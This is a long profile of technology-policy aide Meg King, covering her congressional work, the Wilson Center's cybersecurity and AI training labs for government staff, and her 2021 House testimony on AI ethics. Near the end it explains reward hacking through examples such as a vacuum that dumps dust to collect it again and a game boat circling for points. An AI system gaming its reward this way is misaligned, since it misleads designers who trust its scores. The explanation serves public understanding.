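# Meg King's career in technology policy: Congress, the Wilson Center and after

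## Work for Congress and the Pentagon

Meg King is an American technology policy specialist who has worked for a member of Congress, the Defense Department, the Wilson Center, the Department of Homeland Security and the chipmaker NVIDIA. At the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, she started free seminars on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence for government staff and directed a research program on emerging technology. Her career is of interest mainly for the seminars, because members of Congress depend on aides for technical advice and King had been one of those aides.

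Congress created the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, known as the Wilson Center, in 1968 as a memorial to the president. The U.S. Code establishes it within the Smithsonian Institution to strengthen the relation between "the world of learning and the world of public affairs." It is nonpartisan and receives federal money. It is now far smaller than it was when King worked there. An executive order of March 14, 2025 directed the center to shrink to the minimum its statute requires, and the Wilson Center (2025) told its members that it was ending its planned programming, apart from a few fellowships. About 130 employees went on leave that April, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center* (2025), citing The New York Times. Bravender (2025), in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*, called what remained "a shell of its former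 self." In 2026 the Wilson Center's *Staff Team* page listed nine employees and a consultant.

### Aide to Jane Harman

An aide in Congress may work for a single member or for a committee. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003), a fact sheet from Congress's research service, describes both jobs. Members hire their personal staff and decide what they do. A House member may employ 18 people full-time and four part-time, whose work ranges from developing legislation to answering mail. Committees hire their own staff, who plan hearings, draft and analyze bills, write committee reports and help members during floor debate. But aides on either payroll commonly do both kinds of work, according to *The Role of Congressional Staff* (SGIM, 2018), a guide on the website of a physicians' society.

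King's first job was as a research assistant on the Homeland Security Project at the Center for the Study of the Presidency, according to the World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Meg King*, which gives no years for the job. The biography lists her next job, from 2008 to 2011, as senior legislative assistant to the chair of the House Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Intelligence, Information Sharing, and Terrorism Risk Assessment.

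Jane Harman, a California Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. She was appointed on January 18, 2007, according to a press release from her office (Office of Rep. Jane Harman, 2007), and held the post through both Congresses from 2007 to 2011, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' official profile, *Jane F. Harman*. So King worked for the same chair throughout. The subcommittee handled domestic intelligence, information sharing between agencies, threat assessments and oversight of the Secret Service.

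Harman was more senior than most subcommittee chairs. She had been a Senate aide herself in the 1970s, entered the House in 1993, left to run for governor of California, and returned in 2001. She then became the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. When the Democrats won the majority in 2006, she did not become chair, and she left the committee. She resigned from Congress on February 28, 2011 to run the Wilson Center. She was the first woman to do so, according to the center's biography, *Jane Harman*. King later joined her there as an adviser to the center's president.

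King's title in Congress was probably "senior legislative assistant," which appears in her World Economic Forum biography. It is the most specific of the three titles in her official biographies, and it comes with dates. Wilson Center's *Meg King* has "senior staff member," and NVIDIA's *Meg King*, an author page on the company's blog, has "legislative aide." Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), a study of 1,377 job advertisements from members' offices, describes a senior legislative assistant as someone who advises the member, manages the member's work on assigned issues and helps the member in committee, typically with two to five years of relevant experience. A legislative aide does more of the letters, memos and research. But the study also notes that offices use titles loosely, and the titles in the other two biographies may simply be paraphrases.

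King was most likely on Harman's personal staff, covering the subcommittee's subjects, rather than on the committee's staff. The Congressional Research Service found both of the specific titles in members' personal offices, whereas Pontius and Bullock give "counsel" and "professional staff member" as typical committee titles. In a floor speech in September 2010, Harman thanked four people from the House and Senate homeland security committees and then "my own staffer, Meg King." None of the biographies mentions work for any other committee.

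### The cyberspace bill

According to her Wilson Center biography, King worked on two bills, including the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010, whose introduction in the House she "negotiated."

Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper wrote the original bill, S. 3480, and introduced it on June 10, 2010. Within days Harman and Peter King, a New York Republican, announced that they would sponsor a House version, in what Cacas (2010), reporting for Federal News Network, called "an unusual show of bipartisanship." They introduced the companion bill, H.R. 5548, on June 16. In the record, "Mr. King" and "Ranking Member King" refer to the congressman, not to Meg King.

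In *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010*, the statement accompanying the bill, Harman (2010) compared a major cyberattack to the oil then pouring from a broken pipe on the sea floor. She argued that the government lacked steady leadership on the problem and had no settled authority to act in an emergency. The bill would create an Office of Cyberspace Policy in the White House to write a national strategy. It would also create a National Center for Cybersecurity and Communications inside the Department of Homeland Security to look for weaknesses, assess threats and oversee US-CERT, the government's computer emergency response team. The center would work with companies on security requirements for vital systems such as the electric grid, and would have to have a privacy officer. The bill also addressed risks in the supply chain for the government's technology.

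Harman called the part on emergencies "the key section." In a catastrophic attack, the president could, in consultation with Congress, impose security measures on the networks that run critical infrastructure. This was a large power because much of that infrastructure is privately owned. But a president who declared a "national cyber emergency" still could not set aside the federal laws on wiretapping, electronic privacy and foreign intelligence surveillance, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *New Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010).

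The House never voted on the bill. ProPublica's *H.R.5548*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that it was referred to six committees, including Oversight and Government Reform, which had the lead, and Homeland Security, where Harman sat. It then went to four subcommittees, and the last major action was on September 13, 2010. The Senate original got further, clearing the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in June, but ProPublica's *S.3480* lists no major action after December 15.

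By November Harman was co-sponsoring a competing bill by Bennie Thompson, the chairman of the full Homeland Security Committee, according to Nextgov's *House DHS Cyber Bill Unveiled* (2010). Thompson's bill would expand the department's cybersecurity powers without creating new posts in the White House. Harman may have backed both bills on the merits, but her support for the second does not seem to be a sign that the first was advancing.

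In her statement, Harman credited the three senators and Peter King but mentioned no staff, so the biography is the only source for the claim that Meg King negotiated the bill's introduction. The claim is plausible, because somebody had to settle terms between a Democratic office, a Republican one and the senators, and an aide who handled homeland security for Harman would be an obvious choice. It is also modest, since it covers only the bill's introduction and not its design, which was the senators' work.

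The biography also says that "key components" of the bill became law in 2015, but credit for this is harder to assign. The bill expired in January 2011 with the Congress that considered it, so the claim can only mean that later legislation included similar provisions, some four years after King had left Harman's office. The biography names neither the statute nor the components, and the claim rests on the biography alone. The bill included a White House office, a center at Homeland Security and a presidential emergency power, and a later law could have contained one of these but left out the part that Harman thought most important.

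### The over-classification law

The other bill did become law, and here there is independent evidence of King's involvement.

Over-classification means marking information secret when it does not need to be. In Congressional Record's *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010), Harman said officials often did it "to protect turf or avoid embarrassment." She was most concerned about the effect on local police. She expected police and other first responders, rather than analysts in Washington, to come across the next terrorist plot, and she cited the police of Torrance, California, who had uncovered a plan to attack military and religious sites in her district. But an officer without a security clearance cannot receive a warning stamped "secret." The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 had similarly concluded that the system's security requirements encouraged too much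 classification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew.

The U.S. Congress's *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010) requires the Department of Homeland Security to appoint a Classified Information Advisory Officer to train state, local and tribal governments and private companies. The training covers how to challenge a classification, apply for clearances, and answer requests about classified matters without disclosing classified information to people who lack clearance. Where appropriate, the department must also prepare both classified and unclassified versions of intelligence reports that it can reasonably expect to help these governments and companies.

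For the intelligence agencies, the main change is to the format of reports. The law calls for guidance to standardize them and for greater use of "portion marking," in which each part of a document carries its own classification. If one paragraph of a five-paragraph report would expose an informant, an agency can then remove it and send a police department the other four, instead of withholding the whole report as secret.

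The remaining provisions apply across the government. Officials with the authority to originally classify information need training every year. Those who only carry existing classifications into new documents need it at least every two years. Nobody may start or continue classifying without this training. Agencies may consider careful classification when awarding cash bonuses. Inspectors general had to evaluate their agencies' practices by the end of September 2013 and again by the end of September 2016, and to look for rules or habits that led to misclassification.

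These remedies are mostly procedural. A presidential executive order continued to set the standards for what counts as secret, and the law sets no new penalty for an official who classifies too much. If Harman was right that officials overclassified to protect their turf and avoid embarrassment, training would address only part of the problem. The inspectors' reviews were more likely to find the rest, though the law requires inspectors only to report and make recommendations.

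According to the House profile of Harman, an earlier version of the bill passed the House in the Congress of 2007–2008 but failed in the Senate. Harman tried again on January 15, 2009, with a version that would have set up a prevention program within the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Digest for H.R. 553* (2009), a summary for House members. The House passed it by voice vote on February 3. The Senate approved the bill unanimously on September 27, 2010, after replacing the text with the broader one that became law. The House accepted the Senate's version the next day, and President Obama signed it on October 7. The law's official title still refers to a Homeland Security "strategy" to prevent over-classification, a remnant of the older bill, but no section of the law requires one.

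According to the Wilson Center biography, King "shepherded passage" of the act. Harman's thanks on the House floor, just before the final vote, partly support this. They show that King worked on the bill and that Harman thought the work worth mentioning in public, but not what the work was. Harman also thanked Christian Beckner, Brandon Milhorn, Vance Serchuk and Rosaline Cohen of the two committees' staffs, along with the senior members who "cleared the way" for the bill, so King was one of several people who got it through. She also missed the start of the effort, if the dates in the World Economic Forum biography are right. Harman told the House that it had taken "3 long years," which puts its start in 2007, a year before King's job began. "Shepherded" is a fair word for an aide who took up an existing bill and worked on it until it passed.

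### The Pentagon

King also worked for the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the Defense Department helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. Her title was "international manager" according to the Wilson Center biography, and "international project manager" according to the World Economic Forum and NVIDIA pages. None of the biographies gives dates for the job. The order in which they usually list her posts suggests that she held it after working in Harman's office, so no earlier than 2011, and before joining the Wilson Center, where she founded the training labs in 2015 according to the NVIDIA page.

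According to the Wilson Center biography, King developed the strategy for a new program that the Office of the Secretary of Defense set up in sub-Saharan Africa to address "major digital and physical security gaps in high-risk facilities." The biography is the only source for this work, and it leaves out the countries, the kind of facility and whether the Pentagon carried out the strategy.

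## Training government staff in cybersecurity and AI

King's first known posts at the Wilson Center were "Strategic and National Security Advisor" to its president, Harman, and director of the Digital Futures Project, which worked on cybersecurity policy. Her World Economic Forum biography lists the two jobs together and gives no dates. The project's *Program Staff* page lists only King and an assistant. The Wilson Center's *Digital Futures Project* describes the project as a resource for policymakers facing new technology that "traditional legal and political authorities" understood poorly. Over the years, its subjects included disinformation, blockchain and the deterrence of cyberattacks.

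King also ran a course for congressional staff, which grew into the center's Technology Labs.

### The Congressional Cybersecurity Lab

On November 17, 2015, the Hewlett Foundation, a California philanthropy, awarded the Wilson Center a two-year, $400,000 grant to create a Congressional Cybersecurity Lab. The lab was meant to teach "cyber fundamentals to a nonexpert policymaking audience" and build a lasting network among the aides who attended, according to the foundation's grant record, *Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars*.

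The first seminar series began in January 2016, and later ones soon had a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber*. King told the reporter that cybersecurity scared people because they might not understand how the technology worked, and "it's that scary factor that we are trying to remove." This was a modest goal, since six weeks was too short to train an aide as an engineer but might be enough for the aide to stop avoiding the subject. The Mac Observer's *Think Tank's Congressional Cybersecurity Lab Would Educate Politicians* expressed a larger hope, that Congress would learn why a back door in encryption is open to everyone, but noted that the lab was so far an idea with a single grant.

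Accounts differ on who started the labs. Nextgov/FCW reported in January 2016 that Harman "initiated the idea" after a similar foreign policy program attracted interest from congressional staff. King's NVIDIA and Wilson Center biographies both credit her with founding the labs.

Both accounts can be true. Harman could easily have proposed a cybersecurity version of an existing course, leaving King to build and run it. The news report has the advantage of dating from the lab's first month, whereas biographies tend to overstate their subjects' roles. But it also names King as the person running the lab, and her NVIDIA biography gives the founding year as 2015, which fits the date of the grant. "Founder" seems fair if it means the person who set up the labs rather than the person who thought of them.

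The Cybersecurity Lab kept roughly the same length and class size as the center's Congressional Foreign Policy School, which an earlier Hewlett grant had paid for. The school was a pilot of two courses lasting six to eight weeks, each for 20 to 25 staff, with a study trip at the end.

The lab was free but required an application. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* invites mid- to senior-level congressional staff who know the legislative process and want a career in national security policy. King's own job under Harman would have qualified her. According to the Wilson Center's *FAQ*, the center planned to accept no more than 25 people for each series. It strongly preferred people working in Congress, including fellows and officials on loan from federal agencies. Applicants did not need to be working on technology already. They could include a letter from a member of Congress,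 or from a chief of staff if the member was too busy.

Each series had six seminars. Engineers and scholars from companies, government and nonprofit groups explained how networks work and are defended, who attacks them and with what tools, and which parts of government and industry have to respond. Every seminar also included a tabletop exercise, in which small groups acted out a scenario that emphasized the role of Congress. This suited the aides, who have to advise members who want to hold hearings or write bills about cyberattacks.

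Anyone who attended at least five of the six seminars joined an alumni network, which offered private briefings, workshops, study trips and roundtables. The Wilson Center later added master classes with experts.

After its first grant for the lab, the Hewlett Foundation added $45,000 in August 2017 to cover three more months and $305,000 in February 2018 for another two years, bringing the total to $750,000. This was a small part of Hewlett's spending on cybersecurity policy, which reached $163.6 million over ten years, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023).

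In August 2017 King took the lab to Seattle for a two-day boot camp with the University of Washington. *48-hour cybersecurity bootcamp at UW* (2017), by the university's Jackson School of International Studies, gives the most detail about who taught at any of the labs. The 12 participants came from offices representing seven states, from a Senate and a House committee, and from West Point. Boeing briefed them on aviation security. Microsoft covered cybercrime and its proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention," and Amazon covered AI and the security of internet-connected devices. Professors of law, computer science and international studies presented their research, and Agnes Kirk, Washington State's chief information security officer, described the state's problems protecting data. Carnegie Corporation of New York, another philanthropy, paid part of the cost.

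Having companies teach the aides who help to regulate them raises an obvious worry. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), which reviewed its early cybersecurity grants, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and officials. More than half of those who discussed corporate influence on policy thought it did more harm than good. The Seattle program at least included academics and a state official alongside the companies. The balance is harder to judge for the regular seminars in Washington, because the center ran them off the record and described the teachers only in general terms.

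### The AI Lab

The center then applied the same format to artificial intelligence. The AI Lab probably began in 2018 or 2019. On June 1, 2020, the Wilson Center (2020) announced that the sixth AI series would start on June 12. Unless some of the five earlier series overlapped, they took at least 30 weeks in total, so the first must have begun by about mid-November 2019.

The sixth series moved online because of the pandemic and met on six Fridays. It covered basic questions: what machine learning is, how neural networks work, what autonomous systems can do now and may do later, who the main players are, and what AI will mean for national security.

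The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* gives a fuller syllabus from 2024. It may differ from the one King used, though the page still opens with the questions from 2020. The first week was "AI 101," the second covered bias, transparency and fairness, and the third included a hands-on workshop in data science and machine learning. The fourth week covered national security and innovation, the fifth covered China, and the sixth, "AI 102," covered applications. Two of the six weeks were about security and geopolitics, which fits a course for people who "aspire to a career shaping national security policy."

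At first, the Wilson Center routinely offered the course only to congressional staff. Its *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern*, an account of a December 2020 panel, promised seminars for the executive branch "soon." By October 2021, King was describing training for both groups. The center taught them in separate series because it considered their needs different.

### The exercises

Participants in the AI Lab worked on computers, whereas the tabletop exercises in the Cybersecurity Lab needed only a scenario and people to act it out. In *Beyond I, Robot*, her testimony for a House hearing on AI and ethics, King (2021) described three things participants had done or seen in the AI Lab.

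In one exercise King described, participants used a toy model of a supply chain to try to predict whether a package would arrive on time, and why. They then tried to improve the prediction by changing variables "such as product weight and month of purchase."

King did not describe the data, but an invented example shows how such an exercise can work. Suppose that a shop has records of 1,000 past orders:

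| Type of order | Orders | On time | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light product, any month | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Heavy product, bought in December | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Heavy product, bought in another month | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| All orders | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

A model with no variables can predict "on time" for every package and be right 80% of the time without ever catching a late one. So 80% accuracy here doesn't show that a model can identify late packages.

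Adding the product's weight as a variable leaves the score at 80%, even though weight is informative. Heavy products are late much more often than light ones (130 times in 300, against 70 in 700), but most still arrive on time, so "on time" remains the better prediction for both groups.

Adding the month of purchase makes a difference. Heavy products bought in December are late 80% of the time, so the model should predict "late" for those and "on time" for everything else. It is then right about 860 of the 1,000 orders, or 86%. It catches 80 of the 200 late packages, misses the other 120, and wrongly flags 20 that arrived on time.

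King said that participants studied "why accuracy levels matter," and the example suggests why an aide should care. If a company tells a committee that its fraud detector is 86% accurate, the aide can ask how accurate a model would be if it never predicted fraud, and how many real cases the detector misses. It is harder to find out why orders are late. The model shows that heavy December orders tend to be late, but the cause could be holiday traffic, bad weather or a short-staffed warehouse, and the table doesn't show which. The shop would also have to try the model on new orders, because a pattern in old records may not last.

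In another exercise, some participants used a language model, a system that generates text by predicting likely next words, to produce what King called "the first ever AI-drafted legislation." She cited this as an example of AI performing "spectacularly." Her claim that it was the first is hard to check because she did not name the model, quote the text or say that any member introduced it as a bill. Language models can imitate legislation well because it has a fixed structure and many stock phrases. That does not show that the draft would have worked as law, though the legislative aides in the room were well placed to judge it.

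In the third example, participants watched a publicly available generative adversarial network fail. Given a particular image, it produced a distorted picture of a monster instead of a human. Such a network consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one that produces images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. King used the monster to illustrate how deep learning systems can do very well on most inputs and then fail badly on an unusual one.

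### Stanford's boot camps

Stanford University began training congressional staff before King's lab did. It has run boot camps for them since 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a program booklet from the university's AI institute. The August 2015 boot camp, whose schedule Stanford's Hoover Institution published, covered cybersecurity. Aides flew to California for three days of seminars, including one on thinking like an attacker. They also took part in a simulated crisis and visited Facebook.

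By 2022 Stanford was teaching AI in the same way. Its camp that August ran about 17 hours of sessions over three days. Speakers included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and subjects included large general-purpose models, healthcare, climate and the arts. In 2023 the camp had 28 participants, including advisers to Bernie Sanders on the left and Rick Scott on the right, according to Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023).

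The Wilson Center's AI Lab offered each person less teaching than Stanford did, about 12 hours on the 2024 timetable of six two-hour sessions. But aides didn't have to leave Washington for most of a week to attend, and they could bring questions from the office to the next session. The center could also repeat the course several times a year. Stanford had more famous faculty and more of the participants' attention. The Wilson format was probably easier for a busy aide to manage, and it could reach more people.

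### Results

According to the Wilson Center, more than 1,200 government staff took part in the labs between 2016 and early 2025. King left the center before the end of that period, so she cannot be credited with the whole total. With a cap of 25 people per series, the total implies at least 48 full series, or more than five a year. That is a fast pace for a small program, which scheduled three AI series for the second half of 2024. The center may sometimes have exceeded the cap, perhaps when classes met online.

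The labs' total of 1,200 participants is respectable but not huge. House members' personal offices alone can employ about 7,800 full-time aides, and the 1,200 also include people from the Senate, committees and federal agencies. The total counts everyone who took part, not just those who attended the five sessions required to join the alumni network.

There appears to be no published evaluation of what participants learned or did differently afterwards. The center's 2020 press release quotes two of them by first name. Allison called the program "some of the best training I've ever received." Ryan's more useful comment was that the AI Lab had helped Ryan's office decide which AI matters to prioritize and whether to sponsor AI-related bills. The labs were meant to have this kind of effect, but this is a single comment that the center chose for an advertisement.

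The center also reported that two graduates of the labs staffed the Senate AI Caucus, which Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich founded in 2019. The labs therefore reached aides with some influence over AI policy, but the training may not have led to their caucus roles, since aides who already worked on AI, or wanted to, had good reason to apply to the labs.

Hewlett commissioned two evaluations of its cybersecurity grants, but neither the 2016 review nor the summary of the 2023 one discusses the lab. Their general findings differ. Nearly all the interviewees in 2016 thought it easier, cheaper and more effective to teach policy to technologists than to teach technology to policy staff. This is a direct objection to the idea of the labs, though it is weaker if the goal is to help aides ask better questions and know whom to call rather than to make them experts.

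The 2016 review is more encouraging on that second point. Former officials said they had almost no time to read outside research and relied on people they knew and trusted. The review also found that the most effective meetings were small, usually with no more than 30 people, often private, and part of a longer effort. The labs fit that description closely. But Informing Change found that, by 2023, interviewees still disagreed about whether better communication had improved policymakers' understanding of cybersecurity. Grantees also said the divide between technical and policy experts persisted.

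The center had more applicants than places, so it could have measured its effect by comparing the aides it accepted with those it turned away. It could have given both groups the same short test before and after a series, and asked them a year later what they had worked on. Even a rough comparison would have been better evidence than the testimonials.

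## Directing the technology program and testifying on AI

King became director of the Wilson Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) between August 2017 and July 2021. In August 2017 the Jackson School still listed her as director of the Digital Futures Project. She was writing for STIP by December 2020, when the Wilson Center published her account of one of the program's panels, but the byline doesn't give her title. Russia Matters' *Ransomware Everywhere* lists her as STIP's director for a panel that Silverado Policy Accelerator's *The Wilson Center Presents* (2021) dates to July 21, 2021. The center issued a press release when Kellee Wicker succeeded King, but no similar announcement of King's appointment seems to survive.

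King told Congress that STIP studied policy on emerging technologies, looked for ways to make science more open and built "serious games," which are designed to teach. It also ran the Technology Labs. The speakers on the December 2020 panel were all congressional aides, and some had graduated from the labs. They wanted the next Congress to work on AI transparency standards, trust with industry and a larger pool of AI talent, according to FedScoop's *Congressional staff lay out possible AI agenda for next term*.

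### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a template, a mathematical description of a face, and compares it with stored templates. A phone checks its user's face against one template, while a search for an unknown person checks one face against many. Both can match the wrong person (a false positive) or fail to match the right one (a false negative).

In *Broadening the Conversation around Facial Recognition* (2021), Bowser, King, Alie Fordyce and Andrew Carmona studied consumer products rather than police use, which was the focus of much of the public debate. They wanted to learn what good these products did and how their makers handled ethical problems. They counted a product as a consumer product only if people were told about the facial recognition and could refuse it and still have a reasonable alternative. They then interviewed 16 experts at nine institutions,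 mostly private companies.

The most useful findings concern conflicts between ethical aims. Training the software on more varied faces can reduce bias, but collecting the images can compromise privacy. IBM had assembled a diverse set of images and faced a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law over photographs from Flickr. Two of the companies said the case had influenced their decision to favor privacy over collecting more data to reduce bias. There was a similar conflict over where to run the software. If it runs on the customer's own device, the photograph never has to leave the device, but the company cannot easily see misuse. Running it in the cloud lets the company audit its customers, but creates a data store that attackers may find more easily.

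The companies said they vetted their customers, and many refused to build systems for real-time surveillance or predictive policing. But they did not want to be left to regulate themselves, and asked for federal guidance on how they may collect and use data. They also worried about the growing number of differing state laws. Several complained that too few people in government understood technology, the problem King's labs were meant to address.

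The study is a good account of what suppliers thought, but a weaker source of the "lessons from the consumer perspective" in its subtitle, because the interviewees were experts rather than consumers and the companies were describing their own conduct. Its definition of a consumer product also left out people who have no choice about being scanned. Amazon, which sold facial recognition, helped fund the research, according to the Wilson Center's *Announcing Beyond Bans*. The center said it kept full independence, and the study repeats this without naming Amazon as a funder. More interviewees from outside the industry would have made that assurance easier to accept.

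Bowser probably led the work. She is the first author, was the contact for the research, and was the sole author of the preceding paper, *Beyond Bans* (2020).

### Ransomware, cryptocurrency and AI in cybersecurity

King's other writing from this period consists mostly of short explanations for policymakers. She wrote one memo, *Ransomware & Russia*, with Matthew Rojansky, who directed the Wilson Center's Kennan Institute on Russia and its neighbors. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The memo gives four reasons for the growth in attacks: victims had shown they would pay millions, attackers had shifted to targeting suppliers whose software reached many organizations at once, criminals without technical skill could lease the tools, and the pandemic had sent employees home to poorly secured computers. Most of the groups leasing out ransomware were based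 in or near Russia. The memo recommends private talks with President Putin on a narrow agenda, backed by a threat of sanctions on Russian oil and gas companies.

King seemed less attached to sanctions when she spoke for herself. At the July 2021 panel, according to the Wilson Center's *Ransomware Everywhere*, she said that "one size shouldn't fit all" and that the United States had other "creative deterrence tools," though she didn't name them in the published remarks. She was hopeful about China, partly because so many companies sold goods there, and said "we have zero dialogue, so we can only go up." That is a reason to try dialogue, but it is little evidence that dialogue would work.

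King wrote the Wilson Center's *CryptoMaster Briefing* with Alan Rechtschaffen, an investor and trustee of the center. It explains to Congress how a shared ledger can record who owns digital money without a central authority. The briefing simplifies a good deal, describing a "hash," a string of letters and numbers, as the money that moves between owners. In Bitcoin, the ledger records amounts, and hashes link its entries. King later announced a STIP initiative on the subject in the Wilson Center's *Bringing Clarity to Cryptocurrency*, which raises questions about how to protect investors and preserve privacy but doesn't propose answers.

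King's post *Cybersecurity and AI*, published by the Wilson Center on October 19, 2021, describes three dangers. Attackers can corrupt an AI system, for instance by altering the data it learns from. Governments can steal data to train their own systems, which may have been part of the motive for a Chinese-sponsored attack on Microsoft's email servers that reached at least 30,000 organizations. AI can also help people find weaknesses in software, either to repair them or to exploit them. King thought "the jury is still out" on which side would gain more.

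### The argument of the testimony

King gave her fullest statement of her views on AI six days before that post, at a virtual hearing of the House Financial Services Committee's task force on artificial intelligence. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, chaired it. King was one of five witnesses, and she chose to talk about AI in general rather than only about its use in finance. She also said that the center would begin individual AI training for members of Congress the following month.

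In *Prepared Testimony of Meg King* (2021), she began by arguing that companies had little incentive to build ethics into their products, because a firm that developed slowly could lose to a faster rival. She offered no evidence for this, and Anthony Gonzalez, the task force's senior Republican, had just told the hearing that fair algorithms were good for business. The two views are compatible. King herself pointed out that an ethical problem found late can cost a company far more than the delay of looking for it early, but a company may still rush if it is certain to be delayed by looking and might never face the later loss.

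She then complained that most ethical frameworks for AI were "very vague principles." She recommended two frameworks to the task force. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had five principles and was collecting technical guidelines to go with them. The European Commission had seven requirements, and European regulators had proposed banning the most dangerous uses of AI and requiring transparency for others, such as chatbots. Another witness, Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, supported her criticism that the frameworks were vague. He and a colleague had examined 19 policy documents on AI relevant to finance, and most were discussion papers or high-level principles.

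King proposed that a framework for finance should always cover four things: explainability, data inputs, testing and the lifecycle of the system.

Explainability is the ability to say how an AI system reached a given output. King thought it would become critical in finance as models began to assess customers during live transactions. She suggested asking why a system was developed, what outcomes its developers intended, how it can fail, and how people can report and correct its errors. These questions go beyond technical explainability, since a company could answer the first without knowing how its model works.

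For the technical part, King mentioned a method from the University of Washington called local interpretable model-agnostic explanation, or LIME. It explains one decision at a time by making small changes to the input and watching the output. Suppose that a lender's model gives an applicant 46 points, when a loan requires 50. The lender runs the model again on three altered versions of the application:

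| Version of the application | Score |
| --- | --- |
| As submitted | 46 |
| With $5,000 more income | 47 |
| Without an old lawsuit over rent | 58 |
| With both changes | 59 |

For this applicant, the extra income adds 1 point and removing the lawsuit adds 12, so the lawsuit explains the rejection. In practice, LIME uses many more variations, gives most weight to those closest to the real case, and fits a simple formula to the results. It is "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. It is "local" because the formula may be wrong for a different applicant.

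King used a lawsuit of this kind to show why data inputs matter. In her hypothetical case, someone loses a job in the pandemic, is wrongly denied unemployment benefits because of bad data, and falls behind on rent. The landlord sues and loses, but the suit stays in the public record and counts against the tenant's next rental application. The late payments also make it harder to finance the car the tenant needs to get to a new job. Every system involved could be working as designed. King suggested artificial financial data as a possible remedy for inaccurate or biased records, though she told Gonzalez that a range of experts should check it. Checking it would be difficult because someone must first decide what unbiased records would look like.

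King said there were "no enforceable standards" for testing AI systems, so companies tested them unevenly. She wanted developers to have the time and money to involve the people their systems would affect. She also worried that users were increasingly distant from developers, and that nobody would notice early signs of a failure that could spread through the financial system.

The list is sensible but not much more specific than the principles King criticized. It has no threshold for an acceptable error rate and no rule about who should do the testing. Aaron Cooper, representing the software industry group BSA, brought a framework with more than 50 concrete statements for companies to check, though it was mainly about bias.

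### How AI fails

"AI breaks, often in unpredictable ways at unpredictable times," King wrote. Some of her examples were plain mistakes, including the distorted face participants saw in the AI Lab. A system that recognizes stop signs may miss one that is upside down or has tape on it. She argued that combining several models makes failure more likely because they can interact in different ways.

Her more interesting examples were of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on the goal it was given in a way its designers did not want. One was a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. If a room holds 10 units of dust and the machine earns a point for each unit it picks up, cleaning the room once earns 10 points. Dumping the dust and collecting it four more times brings the total to 50, but the floor is no cleaner. The other example was a boat in a racing game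 that went around in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Both systems worked correctly, but their designers had rewarded something easy to count, dust collected or points scored, and the count could rise without producing what they wanted. Rewarding a clean floor would remove the vacuum's incentive to dump dust, but a machine that judges the floor by camera might then earn its reward by covering the lens. King quoted a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on why designers keep having this problem. They choose a reward with certain situations in mind, and the system later encounters one they had not considered.

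King compared this to the game of twenty questions, in which only the right question gets the right answer. The comparison understates the problem, because a player who asks a bad question knows the answer is still missing, while a designer who sees 50 points may think the vacuum is doing very well. King expected the problem to continue "especially in the financial services industry," but gave no financial example. One would be a chatbot that is rewarded for selling accounts and learns to sell them to people who don't need them.

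The post on cybersecurity reuses the vacuum and the boat as examples of "weaknesses" of the kind attackers could exploit, but nobody attacked either system, and better security would not have helped.

Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University, gave a different account of AI's failures at the same hearing. She called artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "imaginary," and said that talk of a robot apocalypse was a deliberate distraction from present harms. King agreed in part, saying in her statement that the risks were subtler than "robot overlords." Broussard's main example was the algorithm that assigned International Baccalaureate grades after the pandemic canceled the exams. It based grades partly on each school's past results, and strong students at poor schools did badly. Broussard called its decisions "very predictable."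 An audit before release can catch such a failure if the auditor knows which groups to compare. The surprises King described are harder to catch in advance, so they are a stronger reason to keep monitoring a system after its release.

King, too, thought AI was limited, describing it in 2021 as impressive but narrow, better than people at many specific tasks but poor at anything that required strategy or a grasp of context. That view is now out of date. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic identified a cyber operation that AI had orchestrated. Her complaint about standards is less dated, at least in the United States, where the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes transparency and accountability requirements as steps that Congress might take. The government's AI Safety Institute has become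 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses more on promoting innovation, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

### Questions from the task force

Foster asked whether regulators should judge an algorithm only by its inputs and outputs or look inside the neural network for objectionable parts. King leaned toward judging inputs and outputs. She said that showing the public every node of a network would not help, because people couldn't tell which ones mattered, and that it would also raise privacy and intellectual property problems. Testing, she said, could show whether a system was safe and legal. She added that outside researchers had found bias in a health care algorithm from the company Optum using only limited public data. But she told Gonzalez soon afterwards that people also need to know "enough about how we are getting there,"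 and suggested explaining at least a sample of the highest-risk models.

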